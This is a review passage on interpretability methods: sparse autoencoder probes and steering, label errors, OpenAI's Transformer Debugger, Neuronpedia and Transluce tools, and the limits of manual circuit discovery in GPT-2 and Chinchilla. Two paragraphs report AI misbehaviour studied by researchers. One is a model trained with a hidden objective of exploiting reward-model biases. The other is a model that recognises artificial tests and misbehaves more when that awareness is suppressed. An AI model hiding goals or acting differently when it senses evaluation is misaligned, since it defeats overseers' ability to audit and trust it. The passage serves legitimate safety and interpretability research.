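Their probes also transferred badly to new kinds of text. A latent described as "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.99. On French translations its score fell to 0.64, and the latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

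Earlier work from Anthropic had found a slight advantage for latent probes on one dataset, using each latent's highest activation across the whole prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues pooled activations this way, the share of datasets on which latents beat the last-token baselines rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. It dropped to 8.7 percent once they added a baseline that learns which tokens to focus on. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they describe this as a recurring pattern in which promising results for sparse autoencoders disappeared whenever they found a strong enough baseline.

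Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in user prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which needed little compute and worked very well, and the team deprioritised fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. These results may also count against the broader idea that a classifier generalises better if it relies on a few readable concepts, an idea that already lacked strong evidence.

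Steering, the other main test, means changing a model's activations to make its output more like a chosen concept. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, reports that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders at this. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a later comparison on controlling which language Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers in. It used a simple method that subtracts one average activation from another to get a direction. The method scored 84.5 when applied to the residual stream and 42.3 when applied to sparse autoencoder latents. The two versions used different layers, so the autoencoder may not be responsible for the whole gap.

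The choice of latents matters a great deal for steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled latents with a supervised pipeline and came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the model's weights. They conclude that AxBench underestimated sparse autoencoders. Their approach still doesn't beat LoRA, though, and using supervision loses part of the appeal of a dictionary that comes with labels already attached.

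### When nobody knows what to look for

In all of these tests, the researcher names the concept first. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng et al., 2025) argues that this is the wrong use of sparse autoencoders. Unlike a probe, which needs a concept as input, a labelled dictionary can return concepts the researcher didn't specify, such as an unexpected property of patients' records that predicts their health. Sparse autoencoders could therefore be useful even if other methods did better in every test on known concepts.

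Labels are essential when a researcher doesn't know which concept to look for. The researcher can then only compare two sets of texts, list the latents whose activations differ most between them, and read the labels to learn what those latents stand for. A researcher who already has examples of a known concept can pick latents by their activations, without reading any labels.

Kantamneni and colleagues' own experiments partly support this argument. In one of their datasets, which contained human and AI-written text, a latent that separated the two fairly well fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI samples tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about style. An ordinary logistic regression, run over 2.8 million tokens of other text, also responded most to punctuation. The researchers could therefore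 have discovered the problem without the latent, although they already knew about the punctuation when they checked the regression.

In a second dataset, which marks sentences as grammatical or not, a latent for ungrammatical text often did not match the dataset's labels. Three language models labelled 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority label differed from the dataset's in 25 percent of cases. Logistic regression also revealed the labelling errors, but the single latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

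Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that a baseline classifier has a structural disadvantage at this kind of work. It produces one direction that mixes together everything separating the two groups, whereas a dictionary can list several differences separately, including minor ones.

Anthropic's auditing game of March 2025 came closer to a real investigation. Researchers trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting biases in the reward models used to train it, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong. Three teams succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which had no access to the weights or the training data, failed. Latents can therefore contribute to finding an unknown objective, but the successful teams had several other tools, so we can't tell from this game how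 much the latents added.

Developers have also used latents to examine a model before releasing it. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a safety report that Anthropic published with the model in September 2025, compared activations from different stages of training. Some of the latents that had strengthened most were related to fake or suspicious content, which suggested that the model had become better at recognising artificial tests. Suppressing representations of this kind made the model misbehave more often in some evaluations.

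In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) draws a different lesson from Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness: simple activation steering was more effective than complex methods. Both lessons can be right, because latents can suggest that evaluation awareness is worth investigating. Once researchers have named it, they can write contrasting prompts and compute a steering direction without a dictionary.

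The proposed division of labour fits the evidence, but the evidence is stronger for the losses on known concepts, which come from tests with scores and baselines, than for the successes at discovery, which are mostly individual cases. A case study doesn't show how many important properties the latents missed, or whether a language model reading the same transcripts would have found them with fewer resources. A fairer test would plant several hidden properties and give each method the same budget to find them.

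### How a latent and its label hide each other's faults

Wrong labels also do the most damage during discovery, because the label is often the first thing a researcher reads. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identifies places in Italy with an area under the curve of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone searching the labels for "Italy" would have missed it. Kantamneni and colleagues found it only because they already had a dataset about Italy.

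An explanation can also make a latent seem more coherent than it is, and this error is harder to notice. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that fires on "buffer", but also on "buff" and on "Buffy", the television character. When the explainer was given only the passages that activated the latent most strongly, it described "the concept of a buffer". Given passages from the whole range of activations, it wrote a clumsier but more accurate description that included the other words.

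A latent for food and leftovers showed the reverse. The explainer described it clearly and accurately from the passages that activated it most strongly, but when given the full range of passages, it wrongly described the latent in terms of prepositions, articles and words for possession.

| Latent | Passages shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Buffer", "buff", "Buffy" | Strongest only | 0.80 | 0.74 |
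| "Buffer", "buff", "Buffy" | Whole range | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Food and leftovers | Strongest only | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food and leftovers | Whole range | 0.57 | 0.54 |

A low score can come from a bad latent or a bad label, but a researcher who saw only the last row would probably conclude that the food latent is meaningless. An easy way to check is to write a second label from a different sample of passages. If it scores well, the first label was the problem. If several labels score poorly, the latent may be polysemantic, or its effect on the output may be easier to describe than its inputs.

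A bad latent can also get a high score. Among the first five latents in Cunningham and colleagues' layer 1 dictionary, the one with the highest score, 0.57, was described as responding to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names and some nouns. That description may well be accurate, but the latent isn't monosemantic. Ranking by score would still put it ahead of the latent for words beginning with "w", which scored 0.55.

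Sometimes a label looks right and scores well but is still incomplete. The label "mentions of living rooms" is true of everything that activates its latent, so reading more activating passages would never reveal what it leaves out. Kantamneni and colleagues started from the label instead and had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The latent responded more strongly to the English version than to any of the others.

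## What can an interactive debugger show about a circuit?

A researcher with a good label for a latent still has to find out whether the latent mattered to a particular answer and which other units it worked with. She can write code for each intervention, but that is slow while she is still guessing where to look. OpenAI released *Transformer Debugger* for this early stage on 12 March 2024. Mossing, Bills and colleagues present it as a tool for investigating the circuits behind specific behaviours of small language models.

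The user types a prompt into a web page and picks an output to explain. The tool ranks the attention heads, neurons and latents that contributed to it and shows an automatic description of each. The user can then switch off one of these components and see how the output changes. InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases Transformer Debugger tool* quotes OpenAI's Jan Leike, who called this "a quick and easy way to discover circuits manually". The process is manual because the user still decides which unit to examine at every step.

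### What OpenAI released

Users work in the neuron viewer, a web application that contains the debugger and a page for each neuron, attention head and latent. Each page shows the component's description and the passages that activate it most strongly. The viewer relies on an activation server, which runs prompts through the language model, carries out the interventions and fetches stored data. OpenAI also provided a small code library for running GPT-2 models and their autoencoders, along with the collections of top-activating passages.

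By default, the server loads GPT-2 small. The user can add one autoencoder for the MLP layers and another for the attention layers, and the server leaves out their dead latents. The tool works on neurons and heads without an autoencoder, but adding one lets the user view the same layer as either neurons or latents. The effects of the neurons and the latents should not be added together, because the latents are another way of dividing up what the layer has already computed.

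Development seems to have stopped within three months. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the last code change to 4 June 2024 and listed no newer one as of April 2025. OpenAI had not formally archived the project, and the licence allows anyone to reuse it.

### How the tool measures a contribution

The tool's documentation distinguishes components from nodes. A component is a part of the model, such as a head, a neuron or a latent. A node is one component at one place in a prompt. For a neuron or a latent, that place is a single token. For a head, it is a pair of tokens, the one the head attends from and the one it attends to. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons and 144 heads, so a 14-token prompt has 516,096 neuron nodes and 15,120 head nodes, too many for anyone to read through without a ranking.

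Every node adds a vector, called its write vector, to the residual stream. A neuron's write vector is its activation times its column of W_out. For a latent trained on a layer's output, it is the activation times the latent's decoder column. A head node writes the vector it has extracted from the attended token, scaled by the attention weight.

The ranking also needs a question. The user names a target token and a rival token, and the tool looks for whatever favours the first over the second. If u_t and u_r are the unembedding vectors of the two tokens and h is the final residual stream, then

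logit_t − logit_r = (u_t − u_r) · h

A node's direct effect is the dot product of its write vector with the direction of interest, u_t − u_r. (The tool also corrects for the rescaling just before the unembedding, which the formula leaves out.) Suppose the stream had only two dimensions and the direction of interest was (2, −1). A node that writes (1.5, 0.6) has a direct effect of 3 − 0.6 = 2.4, which is how much it raises the logit difference. A node that writes (1, 2) has a direct effect of zero, even though its write vector is longer.

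The second node could still matter if a later layer reads what it wrote. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, separates the two routes for an attention head with output a:

logits = W_U · a + W_U · R(a)

R(a) is everything the later layers add, given the head's output. The first term is the head's direct contribution. Part of the second term would be there without the head, so the head's indirect effect is how much that term changes when the head's output changes.

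The debugger covers both routes by computing an estimated total effect for every node, using the attribution estimate from the first section (activation times gradient). A large gap between a node's direct effect and its estimated total effect means the node works mainly through later layers.

The tool calculates the direct effect of an earlier node on a later one in the same way. It computes the gradient of the later node's activation with respect to the residual stream just before that node, then takes the dot product of that gradient with the earlier node's write vector.

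### A session on one sentence

In OpenAI's four demonstration videos, Mossing and colleagues investigate indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Two of the videos cover "name mover" heads, which attend to a name earlier in the text and raise its logit. A standard prompt for this task is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The session below follows the tool's steps on that prompt. All of its logits, effects, attention weights and descriptions are invented.

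The researcher enters the sentence and chooses "Mary" as the target and "John" as the rival. Their logits are 16.0 and 12.5, so the difference to explain is 3.5.

The session's findings depend on the choice of rival token. A neuron that fires when a name should come next might raise the logits for both Mary and John by 2, so its direct effect on the difference would be zero. This session can therefore explain why the model gives Mary a higher logit than John, but not why it predicts a name at all. If the rival were "the", that neuron would move up the list.

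The researcher then ranks the nodes. Here are five of them, all at the last position in the sentence:

| Node | Description of the component | Direct effect | Estimated total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late head A, attending to "Mary" | names mentioned earlier | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Middle head C, attending to the second "John" | repeated words | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Late head B, attending to "Mary" | people in a story | 1.2 | 1.3 |
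| MLP neuron N | verbs of giving | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Late head D, attending to "Mary" | names mentioned earlier | −0.9 | −0.9 |

Sorting by direct effect alone would have ranked C below the neuron, although C matters far more. Heads A and D have the same description but opposite effects, because the descriptions cover what makes a component activate, and two heads can attend to the same name while one raises that name's logit and the other lowers it. The neuron also has a small effect, even though its description makes it seem important, since a verb of giving calls for a recipient.

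Descriptions of attention heads need particular care. Neuronpedia's *oai_attention-head* page lists descriptions that GPT-4o wrote using the explainer OpenAI built for this tool. One, for a sentence comparing two phones, is "attends to the token 'iPhone' from the token 'Android'". This describes a single sentence, not a role that a unit could play in other sentences. The unit is also a latent in Gemma 2B's residual stream, and such latents don't attend to anything, so the wording probably comes from the explainer's instructions.

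Next, the researcher sets head A's activation to zero. The logit of "Mary" falls to 15.3 and that of "John" to 12.4, so the difference drops from 3.5 to 2.9. This drop of 0.6 is much smaller than the estimated 2.0.

A second ranking, with A still switched off, shows why. Head B's direct effect has risen from 1.2 to 1.9, and another late head's, which was too small to appear in the table, from 0.1 to 0.8. Together they have replaced 1.4 of the lost 2.0, the same share as in the backup-head example that Heimersheim and Nanda cite. A researcher who looked only at the ablation would therefore think A unimportant, even though its direct effect alone would suggest that the model should fail without it.

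Head A favours "Mary" because it attends to that name, so the researcher asks why it attends to "Mary" more than to "John". A head's attention depends on how well a query, computed at the token it attends from, matches a key computed at each token it could attend to. The researcher makes head A's attention to "Mary" the new target, traces the query back to earlier nodes, and finds that head C contributes most.

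Ablating C lowers A's attention to "Mary" from 0.7 to 0.4 and the logit difference from 3.5 to 2.3. So C influences A, though perhaps through other nodes. Path patching could separate C's direct effect on A from any indirect effects.

Another trace from C leads to an early head that attends from the second "John" to the first. The traces suggest that the early head marks "John" as repeated and C carries that mark to the end of the sentence, so A attends to the other name and copies it. Published work on the indirect-object circuit, which the next section covers, found heads in these roles.

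### From one sentence to a mechanism

The ablations are the firmest results of such a session. On this sentence, setting A to zero lowers the logit difference by 0.6, and setting C to zero lowers it by 1.2. These are causal effects, though zero may be an unnatural value for a head.

The story about the repeated name is a hypothesis that fits the numbers, and it has competitors. Mary is also the first person in the sentence, so A might simply attend to whichever name came first. Reversing the names at the start separates the two accounts:

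| Sentence | If the model avoids the repeated name | If it picks the first name |
|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | Mary |
| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | John |
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John | Mary |

The researcher can distinguish between them using the other two sentences, which take a couple of minutes to try, but not using the original, however many nodes they ablate. For each of the two, the researcher should check where head A attends as well as what the model answers, because the right answer could come from a different set of heads.

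It would also help to test sentences on which the proposed mechanism should fail. In "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary was tired, so John gave a drink to", both names occur twice. A person can still easily tell that "Mary" comes next, but a model that relies on which name is repeated would have little basis for choosing. If GPT-2 small became much less sure of "Mary" here, that would support the hypothesis more strongly than another correct prediction would.

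A handful of sentences chosen by the person who proposed a mechanism can't show how often it operates. Measuring that requires averaging over a large set of prompts prepared in advance. An interactive tool is poorly suited to this, and once the researcher knows which heads to test, a short program will do it better.

A session is also a poor way to show that nothing is missing, because the ranked list has no natural place to stop. If a thousand neuron nodes each contribute 0.001 to the logit difference, together they contribute as much as a fairly important head, but none of them will appear on the first page.

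The ranking can also miss large effects. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens and scores "Mary" 4.6 higher than "John". The softmax turns this lead into an attention weight of 0.99 on "Mary". The slope there is only 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, so the gradient-based estimate is that removing the lead would lower the weight by 4.6 × 0.01, or roughly 0.05. The weight would actually fall to 0.5, a drop about ten times as large. An earlier node that created the whole lead could therefore get a very low estimated total effect. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) argues more generally that gradients measure importance only locally, so in a highly nonlinear model they can be a poor guide to a component's overall importance, even when averaged over many inputs.

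Ablating that node would correct the estimate, but the researcher had no reason to do so based on the ranking. The same difficulty appears in larger investigations. OpenAI later used sparse autoencoder latents to compare a model before and after a fine-tuning that had caused problems. To test whether a latent caused the unwanted behaviour, the researchers steered the model with it and had another language model grade many of the resulting answers. This took too much computation to do for every latent, so they tested only those whose activations differed most between the two models. They acknowledge that the latents with the largest differences need not be the ones that cause the behaviour.

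An easy check is to ablate some nodes from further down the list, including a few chosen at random. If their effects are far larger than estimated, the ranking is unreliable for this prompt. Another check is to ablate everything outside the proposed circuit and measure how much of the logit difference remains. This tests the circuit as a whole, but it is hard to do by clicking on one node at a time.

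### Neuronpedia's graph viewer

Transformer Debugger reveals connections one step at a time, so researchers piece the circuit together mainly in their notes. Neuronpedia's graph viewer starts with a whole attribution graph, which links the units that influenced one output on one prompt, and the user works out which parts matter. The viewer is useful for tracing how the model got from a particular prompt to its answer.

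The units are usually transcoder latents, which replace the MLP layers, as *Circuit Tracing* proposed in 2025. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes the direct effect of every active latent and every input token on the later latents and the output logits. The resulting graph also includes error nodes, which represent whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. In the viewer, the user can open a latent to see the passages that activate it, group latents that seem to play the same role, and name the group. The library can then set latents to chosen values to test whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

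The best-known example from these tools concerns the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma 2 2B completes with "Austin". The graph contains latents related to Texas between "Dallas" and the answer, which suggests that the model first works out the state and then its capital. In the developers' demonstration, replacing the Texas latents with latents for another state makes the model answer with that state's capital. This is much better evidence than switching the Texas latents off would be, because many kinds of damage could stop the model from answering "Austin", but few would make it name the capital of the substituted state.

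The graph describes a substitute for the model, so its arrows are only as accurate as the substitute. In *Circuit Tracing*, the model produced the same output in only about half of the cases when transcoders replaced its MLP layers. Error nodes make up the difference for a given prompt, but they have no description, so the user can't interpret a route that runs through them. Transformer Debugger avoids this problem when it works with neurons and heads, because those are the model's own parts.

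Early graphs also took each head's attention pattern as given. They could show what a head moved from "Mary" to the end of a sentence but not why it attended to "Mary", which the debugger was good at showing. Neuronpedia now offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that show this too. They combine transcoders with Lorsa, a sparse replacement for attention layers from the research group OpenMOSS. For each Lorsa unit, the viewer lists the latents that contributed most to its attention, both singly and in pairs.

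The pairs are important because attention depends on a match between two tokens. If the query is a sum of parts q_i and the key is a sum of parts k_j, the score before scaling is

q · k = Σ_i Σ_j q_i · k_j

Each term in the attention score combines one part from the query with one from the key. A latent for "looking for a name that isn't John" at the end of the sentence has no effect on the score unless something at "Mary" matches it. Tracing only the query, as in the session above, would find this latent but not what it matched at "Mary".

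### Transluce's Monitor

Monitor, which Transluce released in October 2024, lets a user chat with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and ask which concepts were active while the model wrote a particular answer. It relies on Transluce's database of neuron descriptions. Choi and colleagues explain that these descriptions make it possible to search for neurons by meaning, group them into clusters and edit a whole cluster at once. A user who suspects that an irrelevant cue influenced an answer can therefore weaken the neurons associated with that cue and have the model answer again.

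Transluce's main example is a mistake that many language models made at the time. When asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is larger, Llama chose 9.11. Monitor showed neurons whose descriptions mentioned the September 11 attacks, and others whose descriptions mentioned Bible verses. Both make some sense, since 9/11 is a date and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. When the researchers switched off such neurons, Llama answered correctly.

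This hypothesis would have been hard to think of in advance, which is a good argument for showing people descriptions. The corrected answer alone is weaker evidence about the cause. If the model gave the two numbers nearly equal probability, switching off the same number of unrelated neurons might also have changed its answer. To rule this out, a researcher needs to test many pairs of numbers, with many random groups of neurons for comparison, which again means leaving the interface and writing a program.

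Monitor shows clusters of concepts but not the connections between them, so a user can't tell from it whether the Bible neurons affect the answer directly or indirectly. A user could find suspicious neurons with Monitor, then use a tracing tool to look for their connections.

The debugger's descriptions may also fail to explain a neuron's role in a particular answer. Choi and colleagues found that neurons with a high attribution for an answer sometimes have only moderate activations, which a description written from the strongest activations may not cover. Before trusting such a description, a user can check it against passages that activate the neuron about as strongly as it was activated for that answer.

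## Why does finding circuits by hand not scale?

The repeated-name account in the previous section comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found a circuit in GPT-2 small by hand. The circuit performs the indirect-object task, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Other researchers have since tested this circuit many times, so its weaknesses are unusually well documented.

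### Twenty-six attention heads

Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with common first names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3 percent of the time, and the logit difference averaged 3.56. For comparison, they filled the same templates with three unrelated names, none repeated, so that no name was the obvious answer.

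They worked backwards from the output using path patching. To measure how a head directly affects a later part of the model, they ran the original sentence but replaced that head's output with its output on the three-name sentence. They kept all other heads at their original values but let MLP layers pass the change on. They recorded how the later part changed, then ran the original sentence again with only that change made.

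When the later part was the final logits, three heads stood out for raising the logit difference and two for lowering it. The three that raise it are the name movers from the previous section, which attend from the end of the sentence mostly to "Mary". To check that they copy names, Wang and colleagues multiplied the residual stream at a name by each head's weights and then by the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

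The next question was why the name movers prefer "Mary". Path patching into their queries found four heads that attend from the end of the sentence to the second "John". When Wang and colleagues patched these four, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John". The four heads send two signals, one about which name is repeated and one about where it first appeared. By inverting or randomising each signal, Wang and colleagues found that

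logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

Here p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for an inverted one. The variable t takes the same values for the name signal, and is 0 when the name is random. So the heads mostly pass on a pointer to a place in the sentence, and the name matters less.

Further rounds of path patching revealed the heads that supply the pointer. The table lists all seven groups. The label 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

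| Group | Heads | Attends from | Attends to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | Records that "went" follows "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | Signals that "John" is repeated, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | Sends the same signal, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | end | second "John" | Turns the name movers away from "John" |
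| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | end | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | end | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | end | varies | Replaces the name movers after an ablation |

Together, the heads find all the names, remove any that occur twice, and output the one that is left.

### Faithful but incomplete

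Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. F is the average logit difference, M is the whole model and C is the circuit. To run the circuit alone, they replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over the three-name sentences. They left the MLP layers in place because the model can't do the task without them.

Faithfulness compares F(C) with F(M). The circuit scored 3.10 against the model's 3.56, or 87 percent.

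Completeness asks whether the circuit and the model still match after the same damage. For every set K of heads in the circuit,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms and either is enough to give the right answer. A circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful, but removing that mechanism from both leaves the circuit with nothing while the model still works. There are 2²⁶, or about 67 million, possible sets K, so Wang and colleagues sampled them. Random sets and whole groups gave small gaps. When they instead built sets one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, which is 87 percent of the model's entire logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups in no obvious pattern.

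A circuit is minimal if every head in it is needed. For each head, Wang and colleagues found a situation in which removing it changed the result by at least 1 percent of the original logit difference.

A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backups and negative name movers, came within about 0.1 of the model's logit difference, so it was at least as faithful as the full circuit. Simple knockouts showed that it was incomplete, but a researcher who measured only faithfulness could have missed this.

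### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the same approach on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. They studied multiple-choice questions with four answers labelled A to D. The 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26 percent of the time, close to guessing, while the 70-billion-parameter version did so 68 percent of the time. They therefore couldn't have studied this ability in the smaller model.

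"Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?" examines how Chinchilla gets from an answer's text to its letter, leaving aside how the model knows the answer. Of the model's 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80 percent of the positive direct effect on the correct letter. Replacing the outputs of all 45 with their outputs on a different question made the model mostly give that question's answer.

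The most interesting of these were the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the right label and copy it. Earlier heads appear to move information from the right answer's text to the end of the prompt, where the correct-letter heads use it to find the label. Lieberum and colleagues could compress the correct-letter heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance. In that space, the keys for A, B, C and D form a tetrahedron, and the query tends to point towards the corner for the right answer.

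This suggested that the heads represent "the Nth item in a list", whatever the items are called. Changing the punctuation between the answers made little difference, as the hypothesis predicts. But when the labels were random letters such as O, E, B and P, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The three dimensions seem to partly encode position in a list and partly the specific letters A to D. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing, so that test is weaker evidence about the hypothesis.

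The tools therefore worked on a much larger model, but they were better at identifying which heads matter than at explaining what those heads represent. The study also covered mainly the last steps of the circuit, and Lieberum and colleagues called the manual work "very labor intensive".

Size may not be the main obstacle, however. *Architecture, Not Scale* compares Pythia with Qwen2.5 and finds that circuits are much more concentrated in models with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. This also held for indirect objects and factual recall. A large model with concentrated circuits could be easier to study than a smaller one without them.

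### A hundred billion pairs

GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs. For the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the number of pairs is

458,752 × 458,751 / 2 ≈ 1.05 × 10¹¹

Checking every pair would take over 3,000 years at one second each. Almost all the pairs are probably irrelevant to any given behaviour, but a researcher needs a way to find the relevant ones.

Treating whole heads and MLP layers as the units keeps the number of components manageable. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether the resulting circuits are specific to their tasks. They extracted circuits for six tasks with two automatic methods, in five models with 234 to 1,188 such components each. With one method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other tasks' circuits did. With the other method,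 the difference was 5.4 points. These circuits consist largely of components that the model needs across tasks.

Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but they changed from one example to the next. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4 percent of the circuit for a single example. For heads and MLP layers, the figure was 78 to 89 percent, depending on the method. A researcher who spends weeks tracing neurons on one prompt may therefore learn little about another prompt for the same task.

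### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads took over. They grouped the eight of these heads with the largest effects as backups, but only four of the eight closely resemble the name movers.

A backup that does nothing until another head fails is hard to find. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that measurements of single units in the intact model can be identical for a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant unit. They instead ablate each candidate with and without the name movers present, and rank the candidates by how much removing the name movers increases the effect. This separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an area under the ROC curve of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best score based on the intact model.

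But the method requires knowing in advance which heads to remove. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40. GPT-2 small has 487,344 possible sets of three heads, so a researcher who doesn't already know which heads are the name movers can't try them all by hand.

The problem also occurs outside this task. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured partial compensation for many later heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. Wang and colleagues guessed that compensation comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports compensation in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

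It is also disputed whether backups really lie dormant. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many of them are counterweights, which push against the main signal all the time. They model a unit's contribution as

E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is 1 when the upstream signal is normal, 0 when it is absent and −1 when it is reversed. Suppose a unit has own = 0.2 and γ = −1. It normally contributes −0.8, and after an ablation that sets λ to 0 it contributes 0.2. The rise of 1.0 looks like a backup switching on, but most of it is just the end of the unit's opposition.

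This fits the negative name movers well. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that they normally attend to "Mary" because of what the name movers have written. Without that signal, they attend about equally to both names and stop suppressing "Mary". In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed their formula, and all seven acted as counterweights. The other three didn't, so there may be some true backups.

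### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Wang and colleagues' faithfulness score of 87 percent depends on how they removed the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) varied this procedure while keeping the circuit the same, and got scores ranging from below 0 to above 100 percent. Replacing activations with those from another prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, and ablating connections gave higher scores than ablating whole heads. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, which specifies connections and token positions, had a median score well over 100 percent, meaning the circuit outperformed the model.

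The score even depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89 percent. Calculating each prompt's percentage first gives 75 and 200 percent, which average to 138 percent. Scores on individual prompts also varied widely, so a circuit can have a good average score and still behave quite differently from the model on many prompts.

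Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. Some of the differences come from choices about what to explain. Setting the outputs of attention heads to zero removes everything they contribute, including the information that the next word should be a name. Replacing the outputs with averages over similar sentences keeps that information, so it tests only how the model chooses between names.

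### When both names occur twice

The previous section suggested that a sentence in which both names occur twice would be a hard test of the repeated-name account. When Wang and colleagues tried this, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the wrong name got the higher logit in 23 percent of cases. Repeating "John" a third time instead did not hurt performance. This is good evidence that repetition matters, but the model still usually got the answer right, even though there was no unrepeated name to output.

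Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit on sentences of this kind as well as the full model. With their templates, the results were:

| Sentence | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once, "John" twice | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice, "John" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
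| "Mary" three times, "John" twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did well on sentences that its own algorithm can't solve, because the test removes every connection outside the circuit. The original circuit includes the connection from the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads, but not one from a second "Mary". Only "John" can then be detected as repeated, so the test itself leads the circuit to the right answer. In the full model, head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John".

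When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits for these new sentence templates, they found all the same heads plus some extra connections. So the three-step algorithm didn't fully explain what those heads were doing.

### Convenient tasks and plausible stories

Wang and colleagues chose the indirect-object task partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm". Lieberum and colleagues also picked the part of question answering that a person could describe as a procedure. The indirect-object task is still popular, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because a single-token answer is easy to score and the results can be compared with the known circuit. These are sensible reasons, but they make successful studies a poor guide to how well the method would work on a task like judging whether an argument is convincing, where nobody can write down the algorithm in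 advance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that most circuit methods explain the choice of one token, while complex behaviours develop over long outputs.

Researchers who already know a suitable algorithm may also assign each head to one of its steps and stop looking. "The Nth item in a list" seemed to describe Chinchilla's heads until the labels were changed, and "remove the repeated name" seemed to describe GPT-2's until both names were repeated. Wang and colleagues say they skipped some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time, and their own search for damaging sets of heads showed that the circuit was incomplete. A team that relied only on the faithfulness score could have published the same explanation without discovering this.

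### What more labour would fix

*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) says that automatic methods have largely replaced manual discovery, but those methods still rely on manual work. Gong and colleagues could measure how well they recovered backup heads only because Wang and colleagues had already listed those heads. Path patching and the completeness test also came from the indirect-object study. Nainani and colleagues explained the circuit's suspiciously good results by examining the attention of individual heads, which no one would have thought to do from an accuracy score.

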